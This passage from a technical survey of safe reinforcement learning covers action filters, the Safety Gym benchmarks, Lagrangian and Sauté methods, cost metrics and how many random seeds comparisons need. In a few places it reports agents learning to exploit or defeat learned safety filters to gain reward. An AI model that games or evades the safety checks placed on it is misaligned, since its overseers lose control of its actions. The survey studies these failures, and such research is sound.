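| Executed, and "fast" occasionally gets through | 10 | 9 | Corridor |
| Executed, "fast" never gets through, starting value 0 | 0 | 4.5 | Detour |
| Executed, "fast" never gets through, starting value 10 | 10 | 9 | Corridor |

When the learner records the proposed action, it learns that proposing "fast" earns only 5, and it adapts. When it records the executed action and the filter sometimes fails to block "fast", it learns what "fast" would earn without the filter. It then walks into the corridor and keeps proposing an action that the filter almost always blocks.

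A perfect filter always blocks the fast action. As with the water-tank layer, this violates the exploration condition in Langlois and Everitt's theorem. An arbitrary starting value then determines whether a learner that records executed actions adapts to the filter or ignores it.

### Experiments with one filtered learner

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two driven wheels, in tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside a square wall.

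The car has 72 observations per step in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for an exact calculation of $\Omega^*$. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and a value network to predict whether it could stay safe. They built two filters from these parts:

- The value-based filter executes the proposed action if the value network rates it as safe, and otherwise lets the fallback policy act.
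- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the proposal only if the simulated car safely slows almost to a standstill, since a stopped car stays safe.

Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The value network can allow unsafe actions and reject safe ones. The rollout-based filter is safe as long as its simulation is accurate, but it may reject a safe action if its particular fallback policy cannot keep the system safe afterward.

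SAC was the only learner they trained with the filters. They compared it with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), an on-policy learner that limits the expected cost of violations. They ran each set-up with five seeds.

SAC had no violations on either task with the rollout-based filter. With the value-based filter it had some, but fewer than either unfiltered learner. On the Goal task, both filtered versions of SAC earned about the same return as unfiltered SAC, and CPO reached that return only after much longer training. On the Circle task, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing a lot of useless exploration, since driving fast often leads to the wall.

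The Circle result also shows that a learning curve can flatten before the learner reaches the best policy. Unfiltered SAC was free to learn any safe policy, including the one that filtered SAC found, but its return levelled off lower. Levelling off is therefore weak evidence for the convergence part of the theorem, although Oh and colleagues treat it as support.

The comparison has other weaknesses. CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and SAC's had 256, although the main text says that all methods had the same capacity. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator. A designer who must avoid crashes would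 therefore need a good simulator first.

### The same optimum with different learning

Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to later work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a projecting layer. The learner can treat the layer as part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP, or as the last step of its own policy, passing gradients through it as SHAC did. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same either way, and show how much learning can still differ.

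The two approaches produce identical updates at every step for A2C, but not for TD3, because A2C's value function depends only on the state. In tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a household energy system and a navigation task, several TD3 runs failed to converge when the layer was part of the policy, while all of them converged when it was part of the environment. The researchers trained each set-up seven times.

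Treating the layer as part of the environment causes a problem similar to the one SHAC had with projection. TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of a value network. An accurate network gives the same value to all proposals that the layer turns into the same action, so the slope across those proposals is zero. In a simplified quadrotor example, Markgraf and colleagues show a policy getting stuck on unsafe proposals whose corrected versions were not the best available. A less accurate value network can help, because its errors may leave some slope to follow. The researchers think this is why TD3 still worked in practice.

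The usual remedy is a distance penalty like the one that helped SHAC. With a suitable penalty, A2C improved greatly on the pendulum and the quadrotor but got slightly worse at navigation, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. The penalty also changes the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy under the new reward is the best safe policy for the original task.

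### When a filter misses

A learner can also affect how many violations occur once the filter makes mistakes. Suppose a filter misses 5% of unsafe proposals. One learner makes an unsafe proposal on 1% of steps and another on 10%. If every miss causes one violation, the expected numbers over 1,000 steps are

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 5.$$

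The second learner has ten times as many violations with the same filter. With a perfect filter, the miss rate is zero, so both products are zero and the safety part of the theorem does not depend on the learner. The same arithmetic applies to guard models for text, which also miss some of what they should catch.

If the misses are independent, the first learner has about a 61% chance of completing the 1,000 steps without a violation. A clean run with a cautious learner is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, and even weaker evidence of how it would perform with a bolder learner.

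The miss rate can also differ between learners because it depends on the states they visit. Suppose the first learner makes its few unsafe proposals in situations that were rare in the filter's training data, where the filter misses 60% of them. Its expected number of violations rises from 0.5 to 6, which makes it more dangerous than the other learner, even though it looked safer before.

The miss rate may change even for a single learner as it improves. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a four-legged robot with PPO and a filter that learned to predict failures several steps ahead. As the policy improves, the robot fails less often, so new data contain fewer failures. The filter can then forget earlier kinds of failure and start to miss them. To prevent this, Ju and colleagues stored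 unsafe examples separately and included a fixed share of them in every training batch.

### Training the filter and the policy together

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a filter and a PPO policy at the same time. Their filter is a neural network that takes a proposed action $a$ and outputs an executed action $\tilde a$. Training minimises

$$\|\tilde a - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ Q_h(s,\tilde a) + \delta\big).$$

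The first term keeps the correction small. In the second, $Q_h$ is another network's prediction of the worst harm that will follow, where positive values mean a violation, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training, so safety increasingly takes priority over keeping corrections small. PPO receives the unmodified task reward and records the proposed action, the choice that worked best for it in the earlier experiments.

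Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to an ideal version of this system but say it is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller". Their filter makes errors and changes during training, whereas the theorem requires a fixed filter.

The simplest task allows a comparison between the learned system and the true optimum. A point moves along a line and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward pulls it towards targets at a distance of 2. The best possible controller has an average return of −219.37. PPO trained with a filter based on the exact safe set reached −219.40 with no violations, very close to the theorem's prediction. With the learned filter, PPO reached −220.64.

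Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of the system, here and on a car task much like Circle. The table gives averages over three seeds. An episode counts as safe if it has no violation.

| Version | Point: return | Point: safe episodes | Car: return | Car: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| New PPO policy, finished filter held fixed | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
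| PPO not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No training data from the backup policy | −221.6 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| Half the maximum $\lambda$ | −220.5 | 99.99% | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum $\lambda$ | −208.2 | 0.01% | 19.0 | 95.3% |

When PPO did not train through the filter, it could not adapt to the corrections, and its return on the car task fell by more than half. Safety also fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data and made a good filter harder to learn. If so, the way the policy learned affected how good the filter was as well as how often it had to act.

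The filter also needed data from a separate backup policy that tries to minimise harm. Without these data, only 84% of the point's episodes were safe on average, with large differences between seeds. The harm predictions were probably unreliable for actions that the task policy rarely produced.

Cutting $\lambda$ to a quarter of its value had very different effects on the two tasks. The car still completed 95% of its episodes safely, but the point broke the constraint in almost every episode and earned a higher return than the best safe controller. The point's reward lies beyond the boundary, so PPO increased its return by pushing through a filter that corrected it too weakly. A learner that gets more reward by exploiting a filter's weakness will cause far more misses than in the 5% example, which treats them as accidents.

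The new PPO policy trained with a fixed filter did about as well as the original policy. This shows that the filter worked with a policy it had not trained with, but the learning algorithm was still PPO. The reported figures may slightly overstate safety because Zhang and colleagues chose the safest of three late versions from each run, although they tested that version on separate episodes.

The system also handled a case outside the theorem, in which the agent starts in a state where no action is certain to be safe. Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep out of areas representing people. With the filter, the robot avoided these areas in 85% of episodes, compared with 22% without it. When a push was too strong, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

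Oh and colleagues trained only SAC with their filters, Zhang and colleagues only PPO, and Wu and colleagues only a multi-agent version of PPO. An older study, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), combined one learned filter with different learners. A person watched an agent play the video game Pong and blocked it from moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The researchers trained a filter to imitate that person. The agent used A3C, a close relative of A2C. The trained filter blocked every forbidden move by other A3C agents and by a double DQN agent, and the agents still mastered the game. It also worked on an agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But the Pong rule was very simple, and in a more complex game Saunders and colleagues saw an agent learn to defeat a learned filter.

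## Safety Gym and its successors

Most of the researchers above chose or built tasks to suit their own safety layer, which makes their results hard to compare. Benchmark suites provide shared tasks and measures. The best-known suite for safe reinforcement learning is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019.

These suites use a weaker notion of safety than verified action filters do. They allow violations and limit how many occur on average.

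### A limit on expected cost

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost $c_t$, which measures how unsafe step $t$ was, and a limit $d$. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 on any other step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode. An agent can meet this limit by spending 25 steps of every episode in a danger zone, or by spending 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine.

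In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for keeping cost separate from reward. A designer who puts both into one reward function has to guess the right penalty for danger. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer only has to state how much cost is acceptable.

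Researchers still use this definition. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs during training meets the limit on expected cost, but notes that individual episodes may still exceed the limit.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method enforces the limit with a penalty whose size changes during training. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected cost of an episode. The learner then solves

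$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. After each batch of episodes with average cost $\hat J_c$, the multiplier changes to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose the limit is 25, $\eta$ is 0.02 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.

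1. The first batch has an average cost of 65. The multiplier rises to $0 + 0.02 \times (65 - 25) = 0.8$, so each unsafe step now costs the agent 0.8 points of reward, and the policy becomes more careful.
2. The next batch has an average cost of 15. The multiplier falls to $0.8 + 0.02 \times (15 - 25) = 0.6$, because the agent was safer than it had to be.

The multiplier adds up past errors, so it stays high for a while after the cost has fallen. The cost can then swing above and below the limit. To dampen these swings, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced the PID-Lagrangian method in 2020. Its multiplier also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast the cost is changing, as in a proportional-integral-derivative controller.

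A Lagrangian multiplier can penalise an action but cannot block it, so the agent has to violate the constraint to learn from the penalty. After training, the multiplier has no effect and the policy acts alone. Testing the finished policy therefore shows how the agent behaves once the multiplier is removed, and provides no evidence about safety while a safety layer is active.

### Robots, tasks and measures

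Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals.

Objects in the environment make the tasks dangerous. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but is penalised for entering. There are also fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that the robot should not press, and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels, with no dangers at level 0 and the most at level 2. This makes 27 environments, of which 18 have constraints. The layout changes at random with every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

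Ray and colleagues caution that layers which project each action to the nearest safe one can be sensitive to how a robot encodes its actions. For example, reducing one of Point's two action values slows it down without changing its direction, while reducing one of Car's makes it turn. The nearest safe action may therefore produce quite different behaviour in two robots doing the same task.

The suite has three measures:

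- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode
- the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps

Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the average training episode meets the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met this target could include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues rank every finished agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it.

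### The results from 2019

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities. They ran both learners with and without a Lagrangian multiplier. They also tested CPO, a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO without a multiplier scores 1. Excess cost is how far the finished policy's cost exceeds the limit.

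| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier affected both learners similarly. It removed nearly all the excess cost, while PPO kept 24% of its return and TRPO kept 30%. On the Doggo tasks, it reduced cost just as successfully, but the cost figures alone don't show that both learners failed to learn. With the multiplier, PPO's return was 0.00 and TRPO's was 0.05, although both had learned to walk and do the tasks without it.

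These scores are now mainly of historical interest. CPO's poor ranking in 2019, for example, may reflect the training set-up as much as the algorithm. When Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, gradually reduced the random noise in the agent's actions during training, CPO met the cost limit in 13 of 16 tasks. The tasks differed from Safety Gym's, but Gronauer considered the noise reduction crucial.

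### The later suites

Safety Gym's software quickly became outdated. It connects to the MuJoCo physics simulator through mujoco-py, which received no updates after 2021. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI had not updated the accompanying learning algorithms since their release.

Gronauer built Bullet-Safety-Gym on a free physics engine because MuJoCo was still proprietary when the project began. It combines four robots with four tasks. Gronauer compared TRPO with four similar constrained methods and evaluated only the final policies. No method completely avoided violations during training.

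*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym to use MuJoCo directly and adds new robots, multi-agent tasks, tasks with camera images as input, and tasks in which a robot should run fast without breaking a speed limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Safety-Gymnasium is the practical choice for new work on these tasks, and Oh and colleagues used it for their 2025 experiments. OmniSafe, a library of learning algorithms from an overlapping team at Peking University, can train agents on it.

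*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead combined every safety method with TRPO. Its suite includes two layers that correct actions. One is a projecting layer that predicts the cost of the next step with a linear model learned from data, so its safety depends on the accuracy of those predictions. Using one learner throughout makes the comparison between layers fair, but testing whether a layer works with any learner requires combining the same layer with several learners.

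### Sauté and the remaining budget

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) presented a method that they say works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Sauté, short for "safety augmented", changes only the environment, whereas the Lagrangian method usually requires changing the learner by adding a second value function to predict cost.

It treats the cost limit as a budget for the episode and shows the agent how much is left. In the version used in the experiments, the remaining share $z_t$ follows

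$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}.$$

The agent receives $z_t$ as part of its state. Its reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large number. (Sootla and colleagues write this with task costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise.)

Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps and the direct route to the goal crosses a hazard for four steps. After 20 unsafe steps, $z_t$ is 0.2, meaning five remain, so the agent can cross without exceeding the budget. After 23, it has to go around. Without $z_t$, the policy receives the same input in both situations, so it cannot choose differently. The water-tank layer's memory raised the same problem.

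Sauté penalizes any episode that exceeds the budget, however safe the others were. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and an optimal policy avoids it, that policy almost surely stays within the budget. In practice, the penalty must be finite, and the learner may not find the optimal policy. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté does not prevent violations during training.

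The first tests of Sauté used a pendulum with PPO, TRPO and SAC. With Sauté, none of the three exceeded the safety budget in testing, while their Lagrangian versions sometimes did. Later tests added MBPO and PETS, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment. Both also stayed within the budget but did somewhat worse at the task.

After that, they used only TRPO because Sauté lost less performance relative to the Lagrangian method with TRPO than with PPO or SAC. They therefore ran the harder tests only with the learner that suited Sauté best. In two Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

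The pendulum was also a weak test of the new idea. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget, $z_t$, from TRPO, performance on the pendulum hardly dropped, because the episodes started in similar positions and used up the budget at a similar pace. The comparison across five algorithms on this task therefore mostly tested the penalty. On a double pendulum, hiding $z_t$ made the agent too cautious and much worse at its task.

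### A grid of methods and learners

OmniSafe allows a wider comparison because it implements five safety methods with both PPO and TRPO: the Lagrangian method, PID-Lagrangian, Sauté, Simmer and early termination. Simmer, from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), builds on Sauté and varies the budget during training. Early termination ends the episode once the cost reaches the limit.

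The next table combines results from OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* and *Off-Policy Algorithms* for one task, in which Point has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each entry gives the average return, followed by the average cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25. DDPG is the predecessor of TD3.

| Method | PPO | TRPO | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 (55.7) | 27.2 (45.9) | 25.6 (41.6) | 27.3 (51.4) | 27.0 (67.6) |
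| Lagrangian | 13.0 (25.8) | 18.5 (23.0) | 17.2 (20.3) | 25.3 (28.0) | 21.5 (19.2) |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8.4 (25.7) | 19.2 (21.4) | 19.9 (22.7) | 18.8 (12.2) | 15.9 (27.5) |
| Sauté | 7.1 (20.0) | 16.2 (29.9) | – | – | – |
| Simmer | 8.3 (25.3) | 11.6 (30.0) | – | – | – |
| Early termination | 16.0 (19.2) | 16.3 (22.1) | – | – | – |

If a method affected every learner equally, the difference between two learners would stay about the same from row to row. TRPO's lead over PPO is 1.8 points without a safety method, 10.8 with PID-Lagrangian and 0.3 with early termination. On the same task with the Car robot, PID-Lagrangian also widens TRPO's lead, from 3.2 to 14.9. But with PID-Lagrangian, PPO earned more than TRPO on five of the six tasks with a speed limit, so even the direction of the interaction seems to depend on the task.

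Switching from the ordinary multiplier to PID-Lagrangian also had mixed effects on the off-policy learners. DDPG earned slightly more reward, TD3 became safer but earned less, and SAC became less safe and earned less. TD3, SAC and DDPG trained for 3 million steps and PPO and TRPO for 10 million, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than those within each group.

Random variation makes many of these differences uncertain. PPO with the Lagrangian method had an average cost of 25.8 with a standard deviation of 35.0. This average is slightly over the limit, but another set of runs could easily average below it. TRPO meets the limit with the Lagrangian method but not with Sauté, while PPO meets it only with Sauté.

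Sauté's protection was incomplete with both learners. With TRPO, the average cost was 29.9, above the limit of 25. With PPO, the average was 20.0, but some of the underlying values must have exceeded the limit, because the standard deviation was 21.9. It could have been at most about 10 if every value had stayed within the limit.

Under early termination, the average cost on the harder button tasks is often exactly 25.00, with a standard deviation of zero. Ji, Zhou and colleagues explain that this comes from the stopping rule. The episode ends when the agent has used its whole cost budget, so the average is weak evidence of how carefully the policy would act if the episode continued.

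Results can depend more on the software version than on the learner. In the 2023 OmniSafe paper, TRPO with Sauté earned 1.9 on the Car version of the task, and PPO with Sauté earned −0.7. OmniSafe's online documentation gives 16.7 and 7.1 for the same task and cost limit. Both increases are larger than the gap between the two learners in the paper, and neither source explains them.

### Limits of the suites as a test

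Safety Gym and its successors mostly rank complete algorithms. A high rank for TRPO with PID-Lagrangian does not show whether the safety method, the learner or the combination explains the performance. Readers can partly separate these explanations using OmniSafe's results, but they first have to regroup the results by safety method and learner.

The grid also has the most gaps where testing different learners would be most informative. OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* lists Sauté, Simmer and early termination only with PPO and TRPO. These two are similar, since both are on-policy, adjust the policy directly and limit the size of each update. Success with both is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism would work with SAC or TD3. Q-learning, Sarsa and DQN cannot be used without changing the tasks, because the robots use continuous actions.

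OmniSafe includes methods with control barrier functions, the kind of constraint ASIF used to correct the spacecraft's thrust. But it has one such method for DDPG and a different one for SAC, so they do not form a row in the grid either. Only the Lagrangian methods, which penalise actions without blocking them, have complete rows.

Differences in tuning are another problem. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that the results might not show each class at its best. Gronauer searched for the best settings for each algorithm and task separately, and found that no single setting worked well everywhere. Constraints worsened the usual sensitivity to settings because they add more values to choose.

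The optimiser that updates the multiplier also matters. With TRPO, Gronauer found that Adam, a popular optimiser, made the cost swing more widely than plain gradient descent. Another Lagrangian method, PDO, controlled its cost better with Adam. Two learners may therefore need different versions of a safety method that a benchmark lists under one name. Testing each learner with its own best version shows that some version works with each of them, but if both get the same version, a poor result may only mean that its settings did not suit one of them.

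### What average cost hides

An average over episodes can hide differences between starting positions. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that policies trained with CPO and TRPO with a multiplier met the limit on average by staying safe from some starting positions and pursuing the task at high cost from others. The task had no randomness after the start, so the dangerous episodes resulted from what the policies had learned rather than from chance.

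Average cost also doesn't show how bad the worst step was. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) instead limits the expected value of the highest single-step cost in an episode. To do this, it tracks the highest cost so far, much as Sauté tracks the remaining budget. If cost can only be 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, this expected value is the probability that an episode contains a violation.

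Neither of these measures shows whether violations come one at a time or in long runs. A robot that touches the edge of a hazard ten times may be finding out where the boundary is, while one that stays inside for ten steps may be ignoring it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of this difference called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For a batch $D$ of training episodes, they calculate

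$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. EMCC is the average over batches. In an episode of 50 steps, ten unsafe steps in a row give 0.2, and ten separate ones give 0.02.

Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms with three seeds each and calculated EMCC for the worst tenth of batches in each third of training. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where the Point robot circles between two walls, EMCC reversed the ranking of the two Lagrangian algorithms.

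| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

SAC had almost twice as many unsafe steps, but its longest runs of them were shorter. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC explored more safely, although both trained policies far exceeded the cost limit.

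However, the comparison is biased against TRPO. On this task, each TRPO batch contained 20 episodes and each SAC batch only one, and the maximum of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. Suppose two learners behave identically, and the longest run fills 80% of one episode in 20 on average and 10% of each of the others. About 64% of the 20-episode batches would include a bad episode, so the worst tenth of batches would all score 0.8. Only 5% of the single-episode batches would be bad, so their worst tenth would average 0.45.

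This objection doesn't apply to a comparison on another task, where the bias works against the conclusion. Eckel and colleagues designed a simple task in which the agent moves towards the centre of a forbidden circle and should stop at the edge. CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, even though CPO's batches had ten episodes and WCSAC's had one. The two algorithms were unsafe equally often, but WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer.

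## Random seeds, sample sizes and reporting

Most comparisons so far use three to ten training runs for each combination of safety layer and learner. Runs with identical settings can differ so much that a few runs may suggest an effect that doesn't exist or hide a real one. Most of the evidence for this variation comes from learners without a safety layer.

### Identical learners that looked different

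Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, and changed only the random seed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. This is the probability of a difference at least this large when both groups come from the same source, as they did here.

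Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a result can happen, but not how often. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already found similar differences with TRPO and DDPG. It also noted that several known codebases included routines for finding the best seed. Using such a routine only for a new method can make it appear better than the baseline even when it isn't.

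Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often false differences occur. They first compared an implementation of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each group. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, gave a p-value of 0.031, below the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use to call a difference significant.

Colas and colleagues then took 42 runs of DDPG, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs per group, Welch's test wrongly found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, close to the intended rate. A test based on the bootstrap, a resampling method explained below, was wrong about 10% of the time. The result from Henderson and colleagues is therefore rarer than its fame suggests if researchers use a suitable test, but comparing two averages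 by eye doesn't protect against it.

Some learners are also more sensitive to the seed than others. In the experiments by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO had an average return of 2,965 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,854 to 3,076. DDPG averaged 1,632, with an interval of 607 to 2,370. A study that gives every learner five seeds therefore measures the effect of a safety layer much more precisely for some learners than for others.

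Training results can still depend heavily on the random seed. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator built to make training repeatable. On a hovering task, five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. Fixing the seed lets other researchers repeat a run but doesn't show what would happen with another seed.

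### How many seeds are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues illustrate it with two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and another that adds noise to its network weights. Over five seeds each, their average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, so the difference was not significant.

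This was weak evidence that the two versions were equally good. If the true difference was the 1,382 seen in these runs, a test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds per version and 19% of the time with ten. Colas and colleagues then used ten seeds for each version, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of seeds per group needed for 80% power:

$$N \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

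where $s$ is the typical standard deviation between runs and $\varepsilon$ is the difference to detect. For the DDPG example, $s$ is about 1,180, so $N$ is about 12. Colas and colleagues needed only 10 because their power calculation assumed a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds.

The calculation can go wrong because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation $s$ from a few runs. In one example, the correct value gives 17 seeds per group, but an estimate that is 40% too low, which can easily happen with five runs, gives only 7. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs for the initial estimate, which is more than most studies of safety layers use for their final results.

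Testing whether a layer affects two learners differently takes even more runs. Suppose each average comes from $N$ runs with variance $\sigma^2$. The effect of the layer on one learner is the difference between two averages, with and without the layer, so its variance is $2\sigma^2/N$. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, with variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{N} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

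Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as many seeds per group. If the interaction is half as large as the effect, detecting it with the same power takes eight times as many seeds per group as detecting the effect.

Testing many combinations of layer and learner also raises the chance of a false positive. A study of four layers and five learners makes 20 comparisons with the unprotected learners. If no layer has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues suggest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below 0.0025, which again takes more seeds.

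### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Many benchmarks have too many tasks for researchers to train each learner dozens of times on every one. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* using Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows an agent only 100,000 steps on each, equal to two or three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five runs per game.

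Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much the results varied. Researchers usually compared algorithms by their median score, which they calculated by averaging the runs for each game and taking the median across games. This score varied so much that it took about 50 to 100 runs to estimate precisely. The larger sample also suggested that an algorithm called DER was better than one called OTR, although the published scores had ranked OTR higher.

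The choice of which scores to report also mattered. The published result for an algorithm called CURL used the highest scores from repeated evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one. Choosing the safest version of a policy from each training run can similarly make a safety layer look better.

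In place of the median, they recommend the interquartile mean, or IQM. To calculate it, a researcher sorts all $n$ scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If $n$ is divisible by four, the formula is

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score. Suppose eight runs have returns of 10, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 200. Their mean is 75, higher than all but one of the returns. The IQM averages 62, 64, 66 and 68 and gives 65.

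Scores from different tasks need a common scale. On Atari, 0 is usually random play and 1 is an average human player. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs from all tasks, so it needs far fewer runs per task than the median.

A stratified bootstrap shows how uncertain the IQM is. For a benchmark with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, it works as follows:

1. For each task, draw $N$ scores at random from that task's $N$ scores. Put each score back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
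2. Calculate the IQM of all $MN$ drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

"Stratified" means that every task keeps its own $N$ scores in each repetition. On Atari 100k, this method gave reliable intervals with ten runs per game but intervals that were too narrow with three.

The success with ten runs depends on having 26 games, which provide 260 scores. Most studies of safety layers use between one and four tasks, so the advice from Colas and colleagues fits them better. They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues would rather avoid significance tests, because readers often take "not significant" to mean "no effect". A confidence interval for the size of the difference, calculated with Welch's method, meets both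 concerns.

### Reporting the worst runs

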